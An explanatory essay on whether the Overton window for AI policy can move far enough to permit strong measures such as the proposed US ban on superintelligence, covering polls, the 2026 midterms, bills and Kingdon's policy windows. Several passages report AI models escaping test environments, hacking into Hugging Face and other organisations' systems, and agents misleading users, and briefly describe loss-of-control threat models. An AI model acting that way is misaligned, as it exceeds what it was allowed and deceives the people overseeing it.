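# The Overton Window and AI Risk: What Politics Now Allows and Whether It Can Reduce Catastrophic Danger

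## What the Overton window is and what is in dispute about AI

The Overton window is the range of policies that mainstream politicians can support at a given time without seeming too extreme. It is named after Joseph P. Overton, who developed the idea in the mid-1990s as senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. People who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted the term. Many of them believe that governments would have to go much further than any has so far, perhaps as far as banning the most powerful systems, and they disagree about whether politicians will ever support such measures.

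### Overton's model

Overton developed the idea to explain to potential donors how an organisation that runs no candidates and casts no votes can still influence the law, according to the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025).

Overton arranged the possible policies in one area at a time, from the least government control to the most. Lehman (2009), then the Center's president, recalls that Overton drew the scale vertically, with the freer policies at the top, so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. In the Center's usual example, schooling, the scale runs from no government role in education to every child attending a federally controlled school, with vouchers, charter schools and regulated private schools in between. At any one time a group of neighbouring policies is acceptable, and a politician who backs anything outside it takes a risk.

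Russell (2006), the Mackinac Center's first article on the subject for general readers, explains that politicians are free to think what they like, but voters can punish those who stray too far from the window by removing them from office. Most therefore stay inside it even when they believe a policy outside it would be better. This makes politicians mostly the last to move, and the Center calls them "more followers than they are leaders". In Lehman's account, policy change follows political change, which follows social change, and a politician who shifts the window alone is "a rare and special case".

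Michigan's school policy shows both edges of the window moving. Russell writes that in the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to home-schooling rules, but not charter schools. By 2006 charter schools were well established, and it had become unwise to campaign for restrictions on the new freedoms. Attitudes to drunk driving moved towards more control instead. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, and it took decades of advocacy to get tough penalties in all 50 states. False beliefs can also move the window. The Center acknowledges that the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction helped build support for the war.

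In Overton's version, a policy is either inside the window or outside it. In 2006, three years after Overton's death, the political commentator Joshua Treviño added a finer scale with six steps: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. Mises Wire describes an unthinkable idea as too radical for public discussion and a radical idea as one that activists debate outside the mainstream. The window covers the steps from acceptable to policy. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* traces same-sex marriage in the United States along this scale. In 1991 it was somewhere between unthinkable and radical. By 2003 it was acceptable or even sensible, though supporting it still lost votes. It became law after more years of advocacy and a good litigation strategy.

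The model's proponents admit that it has limits. Lehman, in *The Overton Window*, calls it "imperfect but helpful". Its most serious limit for AI is that it has only one dimension, the degree of government control. In September 2026 members of the US House had before them one bill that would increase government control by making developers build in a shutdown switch, and another that would reduce it by waiving antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. Both bills address the same danger, so a measure's place on Overton's scale is a poor guide to how much danger it would remove. It does not reliably predict allies either. AP reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, voiced views on AI that overlapped with those of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

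Different people also use different windows. The essay *You aren't in charge of the Overton Window* counts "dozens" of them and warns against treating a rough description as a causal model. Activists have often treated it as one. The Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window* describes how some came to propose extreme policies as a tactic, hoping that a compromise would land closer to their real aim and that milder policies would look moderate by comparison. Nothing in Overton's account supports this tactic. In his version, the window moves because people change their minds about the policy itself.

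### The danger in question

The House of Lords Library defines AI broadly as the ability of computer systems to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them using a program that repeatedly adjusts a vast set of numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to what the company wants. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes. Laws use it as a rough measure of capability because a company can count it before anyone has tested the model.

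Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

AI could lead to catastrophe if people misuse it, for instance to create a deadly pathogen, or if people lose control of the systems themselves. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz describe the main ingredient of the second danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which do the research faster still. If such a system's aims differ from what its makers intended, which engineers call misalignment,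 people can correct it while it is weak but may not be able to once it is far more capable than they are. The UK government's AI Security Institute, quoted by Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, described the worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

A concrete case came in 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers store and share code, as The Straits Times reported in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Nobody had authorised this, though it fell far short of a seizure of power.

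Estimates of the danger vary widely. The Week, in *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10–20%. These are personal judgements made without an agreed method.

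Sanger and Volz note that many computer scientists think the warnings are overinflated. O'Sullivan (2025) goes further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treating inevitable, godlike AI as a story that technology leaders push, in which only they can keep humanity safe from what they make. Some doubters still favour precautions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he allows that this may be a failure of his own imagination and supports prudent steps against the worst case. The technical disagreement is largely about whether AI will soon improve itself without human help and, if it does, whether people's means of controlling it will keep up.

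### Four meanings of "infeasible"

Analysts cannot observe the edges of the Overton window directly, so they infer them from what politicians dare to propose. But a politician may keep quiet about a measure for several reasons, and someone in this debate who calls a measure infeasible could mean any of four things.

They may mean that it is technically impossible. A law could allow superintelligence only if the developer first proves it can be controlled. The campaign group ControlAI says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably. If ControlAI is right, no developer could meet the law's condition, however popular the law, unless research changed what is technically possible.

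They may mean that existing law forbids it. Rival companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, which is why the proposals listed in Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* include the antitrust waiver. A legislature can remove such an obstacle with a single statute.

They may mean that voters oppose it, as they would oppose a return to Prohibition. Overton had this case in mind, and the remedy is to change public opinion. Polls and election results are the evidence for where public opinion on AI stands now.

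Or the officeholders themselves may privately favour the measure while each believes that the others oppose it. Social scientists call this shared misperception of what other people think pluralistic ignorance, and it can be very large. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) reports that, in a representative sample of 6,119 Americans, 66–80% supported major climate policies and 80–90% underestimated that support.

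A hypothetical example shows how this can affect a bill. Suppose a bill to license frontier models needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100, and 60 members privately favour it. Five of them say so whatever its chances. The other 55 will declare their support only if they expect the bill to pass. Each has heard just five colleagues speak for it, guesses that about 20 members are in favour, and so keeps quiet. Then somebody holds a secret ballot that every member trusts and publishes the result. The 55 learn that the bill has a majority and declare their support, and it passes by 60 votes to 40 without anyone having changed their mind about AI.

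In another invented legislature, only 20 members favour the bill, and again five speak up for it. The two legislatures look the same from the public gallery. But in the second, the ballot would show that the bill is losing, and its sponsors would still have to persuade 31 more members.

It is hard to tell which of the two the US Congress resembles. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, offers some evidence for the more hopeful reading. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner where the other guests suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that they worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares adds that several members of Congress praised the book privately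 but none would endorse it in public. This evidence is thin, because most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment, and people tell him that politicians at such dinners say what their supporters want to hear. ControlAI has nonetheless built its work on a similar assumption, that the danger has to become common knowledge among lawmakers before they can deal with it.

### The argument in premises

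Much of the dispute over AI and the Overton window concerns one argument, which few people state in full. It has four premises:

1. The measures that politicians can now support are too weak to prevent AI catastrophe.
2. Measures that would be strong enough lie outside the Overton window.
3. The window can move far enough before it is too late.
4. Lawful persuasion can move it without doing more harm than good.

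Each of the four premises has opponents, but if all four hold, people who fear a catastrophe should put a good part of their effort into persuading the public and politicians to accept stronger measures.

Soares is among those most convinced that politically acceptable measures are too weak. He describes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as more or less asking AI companies for annual safety reports, and he finds it odd to answer a threat of extinction with paperwork. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he adds that remedies for deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. President Trump, by contrast, calls the warnings about AI "a hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks that industries can regulate themselves, and Vice President JD Vance thinks that the companies already have the power to prevent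 bad outcomes. Others take the danger seriously and expect modest duties, such as safety testing and incident reports, to remove a good deal of it.

Whether the strong measures lie outside the window depends partly on the country. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on states to ban superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot. In Britain, over 70 politicians from the Commons and the Lords have asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back such a ban, according to *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post. The article argues that governments accept economic costs more readily once they see a technology as a security matter. In the United States, Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari want both a ban and a pause in advanced development. Campaigners can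 cite these supporters as evidence that the idea is no longer fringe. Still, 70 is only about one in twenty members of the two British Houses, which seems closer to "radical" than to "popular" on Treviño's scale.

The doubt about timing comes from how slowly opinion and law have shifted before. Drunk-driving law took decades to change, and same-sex marriage took about twelve years just to become respectable. Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act on AI. *You aren't in charge of the Overton Window* raises a related objection, that nobody can predict how their words will shift opinion as allies, opponents and journalists pass them on. It argues that years of careful wording by people worried about AI did little, and that the public became interested almost overnight when the technology leapt ahead. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of Congress: "We never do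 anything until we have a holy heck moment." If he is right, persuasion can at best prepare lawmakers for a shock that has some other cause.

People criticise the premise about lawful persuasion for opposite reasons. Some expect blunt demands to discredit everyone who shares the cause. They cite "Defund the Police", a 2020 slogan. Activists hoped it would make milder police reforms look moderate, but Republicans attributed it to Democrats who had never held the position. In the AI debate, they usually cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, in which he contemplated air strikes on rogue data centres. People who agree about the danger have long disagreed about whether it is wiser to start with modest requests. Other critics think that persuasion of any kind is too weak or too slow, and a few of them turn to disruption or force.

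The argument also assumes that the strong measures would be worth their drawbacks, an assumption missing from the list. Trump and Johnson say that limits on AI would hand the lead to China. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, objects to a pause for a different reason. In this view, AI progress now depends on huge investment, which a pause would interrupt and which would be hard to restart. AI would then advance only through the slow general improvement of computer chips, and humanity might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who believes this would regard a successful campaign to bring a ban within the window as a disaster.

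## Where mainstream opinion stands and what moved it

How far a ban on superintelligence lies outside the Overton window depends partly on how one measures the window. Polls measure what voters support when an interviewer describes a policy to them. Salience, the weight voters give an issue without being prompted, is harder to measure because nearly every survey question is itself a prompt. Politicians' public statements indicate what they think they can say without political damage. Sponsoring a bill commits them further, since an opponent can use it against them at the next election, and a recorded vote forces even politicians who have stayed silent to take a side.

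In late 2026 these measures conflicted in the United States. About two-thirds of voters told a pollster they would support a ban, but the bill containing one had not left committee, and President Trump wanted the country to win the race to superintelligence.

### What voters tell pollsters

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, ran the most direct test of a ban in early September 2026. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

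The question combined two policies, so a respondent who liked the temporary pause but doubted the permanent ban had to give one answer for both. Common Dreams paraphrases the question without quoting it, so it is unclear whether the interviewers mentioned any drawback, such as losing ground to China or forgoing new medicines.

Voters react differently to a question about AI as a whole. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, held on 16–18 September. Respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Some respondents evidently want both a slower pace and a lead over China, which is hard to achieve unless China slows down too.

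The CBS and Data for Progress results are compatible. A person can want today's chatbots and AI-assisted cancer research to continue while wanting nobody to build superintelligence. But a campaigner who asks the public to "stop AI" will lose many people who would sign a petition against superintelligence.

In an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That last figure is weak evidence of support for a ban, because the question included no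 trade-off and hardly anyone would argue against human control.

AP-NORC also found that slightly under half of adults considered competing with China highly important, although most of the CBS respondents had agreed that the country must move faster than China. It is easier to agree that one's country should stay ahead than to call that a high government priority.

Wording matters even more when polls ask about extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. In a Politico poll, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A campaigner can therefore correctly say that two-thirds of Americans see a real danger of extinction, while an opponent can correctly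 say that two-thirds do not see a high one.

In the ABC poll, one in three people saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saying so. That is a remarkable share, but far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%), many jobs disappearing (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and economic inequality growing (54%). The pollsters named each danger, so the figures don't show how many people would have raised extinction unprompted.

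### The November midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 offered a better test of salience, since voters had to choose between candidates who differed on many issues. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and says that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI.

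The main evidence for such a mandate is an NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Data centres are the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. Other news outlets say the question was about "AI and data centers". With either wording, a voter angry about electricity prices and a voter who feared extinction would have given the same answer.

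The 56% total also exaggerates how much the issue mattered on its own, because voters could call several issues crucial and the pollsters supplied the topic. CBS's own exit poll also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that they were not the most crucial issue. A separate CBS News analysis (2026) attributes the result chiefly to the economy and describes the election as a referendum on Trump, whereas Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute thought the vote looked more like a referendum on AI than on the president. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin fits the CBS reading better. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration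 and the economy.

Voters in many towns and counties also decided directly on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November, 40 of which went in favour of new limits or requirements. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Some reports give 46 out of 47, which is Ballotpedia's total for the whole of 2026 (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). In Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, about three-quarters of voters chose an outright ban, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

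Most of the measures were narrower than that. The most common kind in the Midwest capped a facility's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and others imposed a delay of, for example, 180 days. National Law Review advises developers that projects which pay for their own infrastructure or generate power on site may be well placed to meet the concerns behind such measures. A company could follow this advice to satisfy a town worried about its electricity bills, or build in another state if the town still objected. Either way, it could train the same AI model, so the danger from the model would not change.

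*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. The researchers also let people explain the opposition in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28% of answers, damage to the quality of life in 15% and higher utility bills in 10%. A broad distrust of AI and the industry came up in 13%, and the respondent quoted on this point wanted better regulation and proof of safety before any large-scale deployment. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, did not mention extinction when he explained the vote. He cited voters' fear for their jobs, energy prices and resentment of "Big Tech oligarchs".

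The data-centre vote is still weak evidence about AI more broadly. CBS found that the majority of voters who think AI does more harm than good also tend to oppose a data centre nearby. The August survey also linked opposition to data centres with intending to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. That link does not show that data centres changed many votes. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed having one in their area but still voted Republican.

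The midterms probably changed how safe politicians think it is to challenge the AI industry. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who called his pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown labelled Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Both Republicans might have lost anyway in such a bad year for their party. But other politicians almost certainly noticed Abbott's change of position, and Overton's model predicts that politicians will follow public opinion belatedly, as he did.

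### What officeholders say and sign

By one count, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress have publicly discussed either the loss of control over AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people across most mental tasks. Discussing the subject takes less commitment than supporting a pause, and a member who mentions AGI once in a hearing about jobs can count as much as one who wants to ban it.

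Fewer members have gone further. In September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In November House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen have joined. Joining doesn't commit members to slowing AI down. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership in the field. It also plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions as they happen and to inform Congress's response.

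Several possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, hurried to publish AI plans in September.

Trump has moved much less. At the United Nations General Assembly in September, he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes some measures against national security risks. A serious argument for his position is that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a country that stops alone hands that advantage to a rival. But AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, and that few Americans think either party has the advantage on the issue.

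The nearest British equivalent is the request by over 70 members of the Commons and the Lords that the prime minister back a ban. Members of the Lords, unlike members of Congress, never face an election, so voters can't punish them for stepping outside Overton's window, and a peer's signature is weaker evidence of what voters will tolerate than an MP's. But a British government with a majority in the Commons can usually pass what it proposes, so campaigners there could get a ban by persuading a prime minister, whereas American campaigners need both chambers of Congress and, in practice, the president.

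### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September. Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, with Representative Yassamin Ansari among its original backers.

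The two sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of superintelligence in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, a ban with that wording might have covered a product already on the market.

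By 23 September, the definition in the sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. That is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but still a lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Regulators would have to infer that capability from tests, since they could not wait for an attempt.

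Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At a combined 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, the chips would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A small firm renting 100 such chips would need about eight years.

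During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train a finished model to adapt it) a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Its length would therefore depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted to help the industry could fill them quickly and write lenient rules.

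After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Depending on how regulators interpret "deceive", this ban might cover more systems than the ban on superintelligence itself, because people have already reported AI agents that mislead their users.

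Under the bill, people who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action to dissolve the company and cancel its charter. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets tied to a violation. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence.

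The bill's opponents include people who take AI risk seriously. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families, so banning advances would be "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). The CBS poll found that many voters share that hope. Some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Steinhauser's group, which was founded to campaign on AI security, gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Its refusal to endorse a ban gives cautious members of Congress a good excuse not to endorse one either.

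The bill's sponsors won support from inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names as supporters Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke only for himself. Scholz considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. The article still gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

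Sanders took up the cause again in a Senate speech in early December. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he called AI a "national emergency", admitted the experts' fears might prove misplaced and said he would rather be safe than sorry. He also cited the votes against data centres as an "unmistakable message" to Congress. But those votes were only about data centres, and a senator who wanted to reject the ban could respond to them with a law on electricity prices.

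A floor speech has no procedural effect, and the Senate bill remained with the Commerce Committee and the House bill with the Oversight Committee. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers, but not large enough to pass the ban on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the Democrats will have 56. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the ban, which is very unlikely, an override would fall about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

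### Kingdon's policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon used the image of a window differently. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he asked why governments suddenly take up issues they have ignored for years. He described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials think need action, and a disaster can add one overnight. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The political stream includes the national mood, elections, changes of administration and pressure from organised interests.

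A policy window opens when a change in the problems or the politics gives advocates a chance to join all three streams. The advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, then attach their ready-made proposal to the current problem. They have to act before attention shifts, officials feel that they have dealt with the matter, or the people who cared about it leave office.

Overton's window is a range of policies, and Kingdon's is a period of time. A policy can stay inside Overton's window for a decade without becoming law if nothing puts it on the agenda. An event can also put a danger on the agenda while the strongest remedy is still outside Overton's window. Lawmakers may then pass a milder measure that is already drafted and consider the matter closed. A Kingdon window that opens too early could therefore be a setback for people who want a ban on superintelligence.

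Events in 2026 fit part of Kingdon's account well. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Politicians had known loss of control mainly as a prediction, and now there were documented examples.

The policy stream already held proposals to attach to them. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up a federal testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, as CongressDocket summarises it. Under the text on congress.wiki, the programme would propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, with nationalisation among the possible measures. In March 2026 Sanders had drafted a moratorium on new data centres. The first finding in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium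 Act* (Sanders, 2026) is that experts and industry leaders had warned of catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI.

The political stream fits less well. An election was approaching and voters were hostile to the industry, but Republicans controlled Congress and the president called the warnings a hoax. The midterms ended Republican control of Congress from January 2027, but Trump remains president. In Kingdon's terms, the events of 2026 opened a window for putting AI on the agenda, but it seems doubtful that the window is also open for passing a ban while he is in office.

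### Incidents, insiders and campaigners

The July breach is unlikely to have turned the public against fast AI development, because polls already showed majority opposition in 2023, almost three years before any model broke into Hugging Face. A YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans that year for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* describes another survey for the institute, from September 2023, in which 63% favoured regulation that actively prevents superintelligence.

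The rise from 63% in 2023 to 68% in 2026 is weak evidence that opinion changed. The 2023 question was whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, while the 2026 question was about a proposal that included a pause. Even if the questions had been identical, chance alone could have produced a difference of nearly four points with samples of 1,118 and about 1,300 people. The polls suggest that most Americans disliked the idea of superintelligence in both years.

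The change among politicians is easier to see. On 25 February 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI and robotics had begun the most profound technological revolution in history (Congressional Record, 2026), and a month later he proposed halting data centre construction. By September he wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, and his office said that the recent incidents had made the law necessary. He was already alarmed before the July breach, but it seems to have affected what he was willing to ask for. The ten House members who wanted faster action on AI bills gave a similar reason. This fits Senator Warner's remark that Congress acts only after a shock.

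Trump knew of the same incidents but drew different conclusions. In June he had set up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. In September he announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar, while still opposing any slowdown. When outages disrupted banks, air travel and email in November, he said he wasn't worried. Sanders suggested that the same outages might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns, although the administration denied that they were major coordinated cyberattacks. Politicians tend to see such incidents as support for what they already believed.

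Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came too late to explain the first moves. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Sanders had announced his bill five days earlier. Data for Progress published its poll the day after the resignation, so it had probably done most or all of its interviews before he spoke out.

Insiders could still have influenced what followed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, publicly agreed with Coxon that many researchers think AI could kill everyone. Two weeks later, employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. In his December speech, Sanders said he was no expert and quoted researchers and company heads instead. People who helped build the technology are hard to dismiss as ignorant of it, which probably makes them most useful to politicians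 already inclined to act. The polls provide no evidence that insiders changed many voters' minds.

The effect of campaigners is the hardest to isolate because their work is gradual and much of it is private. ControlAI briefed over 140 lawmakers, and these briefings may have prepared some of them to see the July breach as a warning about loss of control, where others saw an ordinary security failure. This would fit Kingdon's account, in which most of the credit goes to people who prepare before the event. But lawmakers who were already interested were presumably more likely to agree to meet ControlAI, and they might have reacted the same way without a briefing.

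The order of events can't settle the matter either. Within about two months, OpenAI disclosed the breach and released Astra, company leaders called for a slowdown, candidates campaigned against data centres, and Trump received the Chinese president in Washington. Any of these could have encouraged a politician to speak. A pollster could measure the effect of the breach on the public by asking comparable samples the same question in June and August. To measure the effect of the briefings, a researcher would have to choose at random which lawmakers received one before July and compare what the two groups said afterwards.

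## Laws and government powers within reach

Governments have adopted several measures against the dangers of frontier models, though none as strict as the ban Sanders and Casar propose. Most make developers disclose what they know, and a few let officials take a model off the market. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires companies to get permission before training a model, even a potentially dangerous one.

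### What has passed and what has stalled

The European Union has the broadest powers in force. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

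California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and a year later signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main duties: the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and respect new protections for whistleblowers. Many states have considered AI bills, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that only a few addressed catastrophic risks and that SB 53 was the first of those to become law.

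Other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. California's SB 813, which also takes effect on 1 January, sets up a voluntary system for outside organisations to check AI models, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored it.

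The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" ones and to consider withholding some grants from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governors and lawmakers from both parties objected. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that an executive order couldn't block states and that Florida would keep regulating AI.

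The federal government has mostly asked AI companies for voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

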